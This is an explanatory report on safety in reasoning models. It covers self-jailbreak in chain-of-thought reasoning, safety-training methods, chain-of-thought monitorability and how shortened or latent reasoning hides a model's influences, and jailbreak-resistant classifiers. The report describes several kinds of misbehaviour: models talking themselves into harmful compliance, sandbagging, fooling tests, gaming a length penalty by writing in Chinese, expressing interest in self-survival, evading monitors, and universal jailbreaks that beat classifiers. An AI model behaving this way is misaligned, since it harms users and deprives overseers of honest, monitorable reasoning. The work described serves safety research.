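Models usually recognize that a request is dangerous. Mao and colleagues divided each chain of thought into three parts, in which the model identifies a risk, analyzes it and decides how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model recognized the harm at the start and then overrode that judgment, which the researchers call self-jailbreak. For the full-size R1, the share was 93.7%. In more than half of these cases, the model decided that including a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by supposing that the user might be a student. A language model sorted the cases, but its labels agreed fairly closely with those of two human experts.

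This suggests that skipping the reasoning can help because it removes the steps in which the model produces a justification for complying. Early exit might not help. The model might refuse if software ended the reasoning just after the model identified the harm, but the signals described above trigger an exit only once the answer is stable, and by then the model may already have settled on complying. Early exit would then cut the cost of running the model without making its answer safer.

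Training may be another part of the explanation. Companies often produce a reasoning model by training an ordinary one further, which can weaken its earlier safety training. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* that attacks on one benchmark succeeded 19.1% of the time against an ordinary model that reads text and images, and 69.1% against a reasoning model that other researchers had made from it. If the further training makes the model less safe, a company could repair the model without giving up its reasoning.

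### The price of skipping reasoning

Customers pay for reasoning because it helps with hard problems. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured both harm and ability in the same R1 versions. It compared skipping the reasoning with a gentler measure, in which software starts every chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first" and the model continues from there. The table shows the results for the 32B model. The harmful share is the average of two harm tests. GPQA measures ability on graduate-level science questions, and AIME on problems from a mathematics competition.

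| Method, 32B model | Harmful answers | GPQA | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning | 25.90% | 66.16% | 63.33% |
| No reasoning | 3.00% | 53.03% | 30.00% |
| One short thought | 4.50% | 48.99% | 20.00% |
| Short safety opening | 11.75% | 67.17% | 60.00% |

Skipping the reasoning prevented the most harm, but it lowered accuracy on the science questions by 13 percentage points and more than halved the number of correct answers in mathematics. The single short thought was worse than no reasoning on every measure. The safety opening prevented more than half of the harmful answers and left the model's abilities almost unchanged. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 63.33% and 60.00% is one problem.

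To get the full saving, a company would have to shorten the reasoning on every request, and few would accept such a loss of ability across a whole product. Dropping the reasoning only on requests that a classifier had flagged as dangerous would protect performance on ordinary work but remove nearly all of the saving. If a company skipped the chain of thought on 1% of its traffic, and those requests resembled the earlier example, it would save about 0.8% of its costs before paying for the classifier.

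### Making the reasoning itself safer

The safety opening works because each token a model writes depends on the text before it, so an early mention of safety makes the later reasoning more likely to address whether to help at all. When Jeung and colleagues put a similar phrase at the end of the reasoning instead, the harmful share was 30 percentage points higher for the 7B model and 18 points higher for the 8B model.

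The wording of the opening phrase also matters. The researchers also trained the 8B model to begin with a sentence calling the request harmful. It gave fewer harmful answers, but it began to refuse harmless problems, which lowered its score on a mathematics test to 47.6%, compared with 84.0% for a model trained on the original phrase.

In this trained version, the model learns to write the phrase by itself when a request is harmful, and the training leaves the rest of the chain of thought alone. Training the 8B model took 1.5 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for two older methods. The training reduced harmful answers from 37.3% to zero on one test and from 36.2% to 7.7% on another. The model sometimes repeated the phrase later in its reasoning, more than eight times on average under one kind of attack. Running time stayed close to that of the original model, so the method does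 not save money when the model is run.

Other researchers have had less success with it. Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the same method and found that harmful responses fell only from 39.8% to 28.2%, while its average score on reasoning tests dropped from 85.8% to 72.7%. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, found that the method neither weakened Qwen3-8B's reasoning nor made it safer. Both teams were promoting competing methods and may have tuned the older one less carefully, but a company would still have reason to test the phrase on its own model before relying on it.

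Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own reasoning. They tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, and the model writes a chain of thought and a refusal. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses. The researchers then train the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction, and mix in its normal answers to harmless requests so that it does not learn to refuse everything.

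Many earlier methods used examples from a larger model instead. Lee and colleagues argue that these change the student more than necessary, and they measure the change with KL divergence, the gap between probability distributions that also appeared in context distillation. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction α of the student's own responses to a request, and training aims at some distribution *r* of accepted responses. Then:

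KL(*r*, student) = −log α + KL(*r*, student's accepted responses)

The first term is the same for any choice of examples. The second is zero only when *r* matches what the student would have written itself, so another model's examples add to the change. ThinkSafe does not reach exactly zero because the instruction to refuse also alters the responses. One experiment supports the idea that a smaller change leads to better reasoning, though this is not guaranteed. When Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on examples from an R1 version of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points.

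ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's average failure rate from 19.6% to 4.5%, counting both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The model's reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. ThinkSafe had the best safety score in six of seven model comparisons. In the seventh, a method using examples from a larger model was safer but damaged reasoning more.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the safety reasoning was necessary by removing it from the refusals in the training data. The failure rate of the 7B R1 model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, slightly worse than before any safety training, and that of the 8B model rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. A very small Qwen3 model became a little safer but worse at reasoning. The R1 models were safer when researchers made them skip reasoning while answering, but less safe when trained on refusals without reasoning. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching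 between thinking and not thinking disrupts what the model has learned, though they did not test this explanation.

A company can also intervene only when the reasoning goes wrong. The similarly named SafeThink, from Ghosal and colleagues, uses a separate model to score each reasoning step and adds "Wait, think safely" when the score falls too low. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough. For one model, the share of successful attacks fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. A reasoning model's accuracy on a visual mathematics test barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. However, the scoring model adds to the cost of a request.

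When Mao and colleagues compared safety methods on Qwen3-32B, the content of the model's reasoning mattered more than its length, and the safest method did not save the most tokens. That method, their own, rewrites the steps where the model overrides its first judgment and trains the model on the result. It reduced the average share of harmful responses from 39.8% to 6.1%, but shortened output by only 6% on science questions and by less than 1% on competition mathematics. An older method called STAR-1 shortened output on the science questions by 31%, but it left 14.9% of responses harmful and lowered the average reasoning score by nearly nine points.

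### When extra reasoning helps

The best-known evidence in favor of longer reasoning is OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025), which tested the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models against several kinds of attack. As the models used more computation for reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell toward zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks.

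Extra reasoning helped less when the rules left it debatable whether the model should answer. Many of the other tests had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem where the attacker tried to force a wrong result. More reasoning helps a model stay on such a task. It may help less when the model has to judge whether a user's stated purpose is innocent, which the models studied by Mao and colleagues often got wrong.

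The effect of longer reasoning may also depend on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its o-series models to recall written safety rules in their chain of thought and apply them to the request. A model trained this way can use extra reasoning to check the rules, while one trained mainly to solve problems may use it to find a way to comply with a harmful request. This would explain why OpenAI's results differ from those for R1 and Qwen3, and it fits the finding that ThinkSafe works better with safety reasoning than without. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying both the training and the length of reasoning in the same model.

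In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on similarities to familiar problems. Asked about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. Such statements do not show how a model would act, but they suggest that long reasoning affects safety beyond how models handle harmful requests.

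Most controlled comparisons of reasoning length use open models released in 2025, which are far weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. Training on safety rules may since have made longer reasoning more useful, or better models may now be safe enough that length makes little difference. Outsiders could test this by sending a commercial model the same harmful requests at each of its effort settings and publishing the results.

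### Effort settings and "Answer now"

All the large AI companies now give customers some control over how much a model reasons. OpenAI lets developers choose the reasoning effort. Anthropic introduced a reasoning budget with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and later added an effort setting. In April 2025, Google began letting developers limit or turn off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alibaba released Qwen3 with a switch to turn reasoning on or off.

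When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to switch automatically between quick replies and longer reasoning, depending on the question. Google's Gemini app has an "Answer now" button that lets a user get a quick reply instead of waiting, and ChatGPT has offered a similar shortcut.

The companies present these features as ways to balance quality, speed and cost, and none appears to have given safety as a reason for shortening the reasoning. Adjustable reasoning has spread quickly as a way to save time and money, so its spread does not count as the adoption of a safety measure. Companies also change how much their models reason by default, as Anthropic did in its coding tool Claude Code.

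These controls also don't depend on how dangerous a request is. Automatic effort depends mainly on how difficult a question seems, and "Answer now" depends on the user's patience. A dangerous request can be easy or hard, and the person sending it may prefer whichever setting produces an answer. Shorter reasoning also leaves less text for a monitor to check. And because companies shorten reasoning to save time and money, they have a reason to lengthen it again when customers will pay for better answers, even if harmful answers also increase.

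## Does shorter reasoning leave less for a monitor to read?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can catch misbehavior that the answer alone would not reveal. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that fooling the tests would be easier than fixing the bug, then submit code that passes every test. Shorter reasoning costs less, but it could leave out the sentence the monitor needs. In experiments on small models, moderate shortening did little damage to monitoring, while extreme shortening did more. Models that reason internally and write down little or nothing are a larger threat to monitoring, and they could save even more money.

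### A by-product of better reasoning

Companies adopted the chain of thought because it makes models more capable. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token, so it cannot solve a hard problem in one step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the notes a person makes while working through a math problem. The model writes down an intermediate result, then uses it as input for the next step. The notes are in ordinary language, so people and other models can read them. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this an "accidental safety benefit".

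This makes oversight cheap. The company has already paid for the reasoning tokens to get a better answer, so the only extra cost is running the monitor. A small model at $0.10 per million tokens, the price used earlier, could read the 4,000 reasoning tokens of the example request for $0.0004, about 0.3% of what the request costs. A company may want to spend more on a larger model, because larger models tend to be better monitors.

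*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring on its most advanced reasoning models and on the agents it runs internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, had already warned that the opportunity to monitor chains of thought was "fragile". A company that values the chain of thought only for capability has no particular reason to keep it readable if it finds a cheaper way to get the same capability.

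### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated, from the information available to it. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a stronger monitor may be able to interpret reasoning that a weaker one cannot. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

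Guan and colleagues use long multiplication to illustrate the difference between faithfulness and monitorability. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in the missing fact. A faithful chain of thought can also be hard to monitor if the monitor cannot interpret it. OpenAI focuses on monitorability because it considers complete faithfulness unnecessary for monitoring and possibly impossible to measure.

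The usual score for monitorability is g-mean². In its simplest form, it is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

Many tests use a more complicated version. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a hint that a certain answer is correct, and a monitor judges from the chain of thought whether the cue influenced the answer. Nobody can tell whether the cue caused any single answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. The researchers can only estimate the smallest share of cued answers that the cue must have caused:

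share caused = (rate of cued answer with cue − rate without cue) / rate with cue

They divide the share of cued answers that the monitor flags by this number, with a maximum of 1, to get the adjusted detection rate. The score is then:

g-mean² = adjusted detection rate × √(correct silence without cue × correct silence with cue)

"Correct silence" is the share of cases in which the monitor rightly flags nothing. In the runs with the cue, it covers only responses that did not give the cued answer. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 20% of the time without the cue and 60% with it. The cue then caused at least two thirds of the cued answers. If the monitor flags half of all the cued answers, the adjusted detection rate is 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. If correct silence is 90% without the cue and 80% with it, the score is 0.75 × √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.64.

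The score can mislead when the cue has little effect. In one OpenAI test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability seemed to fall late in a long training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the remaining cases were largely due to chance. They now use 60% of the samples for each question to check that the cue has a real effect and calculate the score from the other 40%. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in the run to report a score.

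### How the monitorability tax works

Much of the evidence on length comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some tests added a cue, as described above. In others, human experts listed the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify which steps the model took. In still others, the monitor had to predict a measurable result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

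Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at the model's actions and answers. But monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI also examined model size. It trained a family of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of up to about 100, gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to work something out without writing it down. A smaller model at high effort could reach about the same ability as a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. But it wrote so many more tokens that it used more computation in total. OpenAI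 calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

To illustrate the tax with invented token counts, suppose a large model solves a task with 1,000 reasoning tokens at $25 per million, which costs 2.5 cents. A smaller model at $10 per million needs 4,000 tokens to do equally well, which costs 4 cents. A company that chooses the smaller model pays a tax of 1.5 cents, or 60%. It could have spent that 1.5 cents on 600 more tokens from the large model and might have gotten a slightly better answer, so the tax can also be lost ability at equal cost. OpenAI uses the term in this sense too, and found that accepting a small loss of ability led to a large gain in monitorability.

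OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. The ability tests covered the same kinds of problems as the training, so they don't show how the models would do on other kinds. The comparison also leaves out delay. The smaller model in the example has to write four times as many tokens, one after another, and customers might mind the wait more than the price.

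OpenAI suggested that developers might have to accept the extra cost of running a smaller model at higher effort as they use models for more dangerous work. A company that wants the cheapest adequate answer would instead run the larger model at low effort.

A cheaper option may be to ask for more reasoning only when something looks wrong. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", and had the monitor read the reasoning they produced in response. This made the models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. Their reasoning about how to answer was more informative than the answers themselves. Like a cascade, this approach would let a company keep reasoning short on most requests and pay for extra text on a few. OpenAI tried only a small number of questions and considers the results preliminary.

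### Training models to reason less

A company can also train a model to write shorter reasoning on every request. The early-exit methods described earlier cut off a model's usual reasoning, but training can change what the model writes. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how this affects oversight in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition math problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with three scoring rules that encourage shorter reasoning in different ways. In each formula, *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

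The first rule, ThinkPrune, cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens:

reward = *correct*, judged on the response after the cut

A response that already fits under the cap is under no pressure to become shorter.

L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt and penalizes any difference from it:

reward = *correct* − α × |target − length|

The number α sets how much length matters. After training, a user can choose the target length, and the researchers tested 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

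The third rule, GLP, compares each response with others to the same problem:

reward = *correct* + β × bonus

bonus = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

β sets the weight of the bonus. In a group ranging from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,500 tokens gets a bonus of 0.25. A wrong response of the same length gets zero, because the rule never rewards a wrong answer for being short. The pressure to shorten responses continues however short they become, because some are still longer than others.

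Lewis-Lim and colleagues had 15 trained versions to compare with the originals, from three models with five settings each (counting the three L1 targets separately).

### Why faithfulness fell

To measure faithfulness, the researchers tested whether the chain of thought helped an observer predict what the model would do next. Other language models saw a question and the model's answer, then had to guess its answer to a similar question. For example, the first question might describe a patient and ask whether she has diabetes, and the second might describe a patient who differs only in genetic risk. The observers guessed once without the chain of thought for the first question and once with it. The faithfulness score is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

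faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which gives a score of 38.4%. The table shows the scores for all versions, averaged over seven tasks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Fixed cap (ThinkPrune) | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
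| Shorter than the group (GLP) | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 tokens (L1) | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens (L1) | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens (L1) | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In some of the other four, reasoning still became much shorter. For example, GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and slightly increased its faithfulness. A cut of that size would save 6.5 cents in the example request, more than half the total cost.

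The losses occurred mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only 0.46 with changes in length.

The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic blood sugar and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning gave blood sugar as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic blood sugar, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still gave blood sugar as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed it reliably, and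 its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

The reasoning also became somewhat less informative. Even for the original models, observers who saw the reasoning made worse predictions than those who did not when the change to the question altered the model's answer. Training made this worse by another 3–8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### What a monitor could still detect

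Monitorability held up better. In the sycophancy test, a model received information about a user's preferences and then helped the user make a decision. A separate model read the chain of thought to judge whether those preferences had influenced the answer. No trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original, even though some wrote 70% less. The shortest chains of thought still tended to begin by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to the user's views.

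The harder medical test used 150 exam questions, each with an added sentence favoring a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained versions. But with the 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune training, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A company therefore could not apply one safe minimum number of tokens to every model and would have to compare each model with its own earlier version.

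Heavily shortened reasoning hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often no longer mentioned the cue, and the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring the cue, compared with 6% for the original. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often kept the cue but presented it as confirmation of a conclusion reached on medical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%, and they gave a monitor little reason to suspect that the cue had decided the answer.

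Some trained models were also easier to mislead. A sentence saying that doctors most often chose a certain diagnosis raised the rate at which Olmo3-7B gave that answer by 25 percentage points before GLP and by 39 after, although GLP did not make the model more sycophantic. A monitorability score would not show this change, because it measures whether the influence is visible, not how strong it is.

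Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test the situation that worries companies most, in which an agent works on a long task and may be pursuing a hidden goal. In preliminary trials, even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete such tasks reliably enough for the comparison. Leading commercial models can, so their developers could run this experiment.

### Why other experiments disagree

Two earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe came to different conclusions. *Aligned, orthogonal or in-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that penalizing length would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalized the number of words and found no consistent effect. The models in that study learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning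 in Chinese, probably because written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would find very few.

The results may differ because some information takes more text to express. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's opinion influenced it, so even a short chain of thought has room for the admission. Explaining a difficult diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, and a length penalty then rewards the model for leaving steps out. The strength of the pressure to be brief also matters. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found small losses in most settings and large ones at the tightest target, so the two earlier studies, which each tested only one penalty, could have found either result.

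Another experiment suggests that a tighter length limit during training can make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on math problems with different maximum lengths. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, though the longer limit produced slightly better performance. They suggest that a model trained with a longer limit learns to ramble, which makes its reasoning harder to follow.

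This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI varied how much a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit on reasoning during training. A tight limit during training could teach a model to drop repetition and keep the useful steps, while lowering a finished model's reasoning effort might remove both. No one seems to have varied both the training limit and the finished model's reasoning effort in the same model.

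Xiong and colleagues also found that training for capability does not always make a model easier to monitor. The gains depended on the training data and were largest when it included exercises in following precise instructions. After 600 steps of other training, another 600 steps on such exercises raised Qwen3-4B's best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64. A company would pay for this training once, whereas the monitorability tax recurs with every request. The more monitorable models attended more to the user's prompt, but their answers did not rely more on their reasoning. Some of the improvement could therefore come from plausible explanations that poorly reflected how the model reached its answer.

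### Reasoning without text

Writing reasoning down is an inefficient way for a model to pass information to itself. At each step, the model reduces thousands of internal numbers to a single token, then works from that token. It could instead feed the numbers directly into the next step. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese" when they want to stress that people cannot read it.

Small experiments show why the approach is attractive. In December 2024, researchers released Coconut, which reasons in this way, and compared it with a version of the older model GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning. On one logic test, both were 98.8% accurate, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). On another, it used about a third as many and was more accurate (97% against 77.5%). *LatentChem*, a 2026 system for chemistry problems, needed about a tenth as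 many reasoning steps as a comparable system that wrote out its reasoning. After training, it often spontaneously stopped writing long explanations.

If a commercial model could cut its reasoning tokens by the same factor with no other change in cost, the price of the example request would fall from 12.25 cents to 3.25 cents. That probably overstates the saving. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists several obstacles, including that latent models are slower to train because they have to perform more steps in sequence. Readable reasoning also has commercial value, which gives companies a reason besides safety to keep it.

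No major public model is known to have entirely replaced its written reasoning, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have moved in that direction. Two days before OpenAI published the model's safety report in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved performance but revealed less of the model's thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, runs data through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Hashim points out that this would let a company get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

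Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He replied that the depth of its computation, meaning how much it can compute before it has to write something down, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so Astra presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning.

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade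 monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But some of its other safety tests depend on reading the chain of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decrease undermines those tests too.

It is unclear how much of the decrease comes from recurrence, because other changes can have the same effect. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with better initial training or certain changes in architecture could solve more without any chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make it easier for a model to control what its chain of thought reveals. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. If they are right, a company could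 lose monitorability by building better models, even if it isn't trying to cut costs.

### What companies have promised

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues promised that OpenAI would publish monitorability results for its most advanced reasoning models for as long as such monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI kept this promise even though the results were unfavorable. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 25 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

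OpenAI's commitments to preserve monitorability are looser. The company aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on the chain of thought during training, and *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports Pachocki's assurance that it is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Neither statement sets a minimum score below which OpenAI would not release a model. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that Microsoft argued in December 2026 that companies should give advanced agents more autonomy in AI research only if people can monitor them.

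Outsiders could check such commitments more easily if companies disclosed how much their models can compute without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this, based on an idea from Google DeepMind. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a disclosure of roughly this kind, but he made it only after a leak.

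## How did screening every conversation become cheap?

A company can also monitor conversations, whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. AI companies have long run small classifiers over requests and replies to catch ordinary rule violations. Stopping people who work hard to get around a safeguard took larger classifiers, and in early 2025 Anthropic's version added almost a quarter to the cost of running its model. Anthropic still put such classifiers into a public product in May 2025. By January 2026 it had a design that used about 3.5% as much computing power, and Google DeepMind had published a similar one.

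### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its system to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model wrote example conversations of each kind, which the researchers varied with translations and paraphrases. They then trained two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's message and one to check the model's answer. The second updates its estimate of harm at every token as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

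The prototype was hard to bypass but impractical. Its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected. Anthropic invited testers to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and in more than 3,000 hours none got reasonably detailed answers to all ten. But Anthropic acknowledged in its public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

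The team then trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. These cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised inference cost by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

The testers who spent 3,000 hours had attacked the expensive prototype, not this cheaper version. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a system that guarded against chemical weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers slowed attacks, but four participants still got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

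### Adoption came before the largest savings

Anthropic turned on its classifiers for customers in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, and described the move as a precaution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires added protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold but wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It also reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to fall short.

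The classifiers still added noticeable overhead, which Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes as "moderate". They covered only biological weapons at first, and customers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. A narrow scope reduces mistaken refusals but saves little computing, because the classifiers have to screen every conversation to find the few that matter.

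Because of practical limits, the classifiers Anthropic used in production were smaller than those outside testers had attacked and had to produce fewer false positives, so they might be less robust, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In one automated test, a late test version blocked 98.3% of a set of recorded attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. But people had devised those attacks against an early version, so the result doesn't show how well the new classifiers would resist direct attacks. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers on conversations afterward, when speed and cost mattered less, but these could only detect a successful attack, not stop it.

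Adoption therefore came before most of the fall in cost, and was prompted by a policy about dangerous capabilities. Cost still mattered, since Anthropic had replaced the prototype with a much cheaper system before putting any classifiers into a product. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) that the earlier overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Sharma and colleagues had presented the same two figures as evidence that the system was practical to deploy. The later team was introducing a better system, which may have influenced how they described the old one.

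### One classifier for the whole exchange

The redesign first made screening more expensive. Each of the old classifiers checked only one side of the conversation, and testers had found attacks in which neither side looked clearly harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

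This took 50% more computing than the old pair because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one, but testers found serious weaknesses about half as often. A company interested only in saving money would not have taken this step, though it would also have had little reason to screen conversations at all.

### A cheap check before the expensive one

The second change was a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checks messages first and a larger one checks those it flags. A flag from the smaller classifier alone doesn't cause a refusal, so the company can set that classifier to flag generously.

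In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. The average cost of a cascade is the cost of the first check plus the share flagged times the cost of the second. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, this cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The first check accounts for more than three quarters of that, so an even better second classifier would add fairly little to the total.

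The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but much of the reduction came from basing the second-stage classifier on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and running it on more efficient software. These two changes alone cut computing to about a third, independently of the cascade design. General progress in running models can therefore reduce the computing needed for screening, even without new ideas about safety.

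### Reusing the main model's work

Most of the remaining cost came from the first check, so the third change replaced it with a probe, which reads activations the main model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harm.

Screening a conversation with a probe takes almost no extra computing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

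A simple probe makes too many mistakes, partly because a single odd token can produce a high score. The researchers therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Another problem is that each training label describes a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge it as it unfolds. A conversation that ends badly may start harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of the harmless beginning. To avoid this, they gave each position in the text a weight that depends on its current averaged score *z*:

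weight of a position = exp(*z*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all positions

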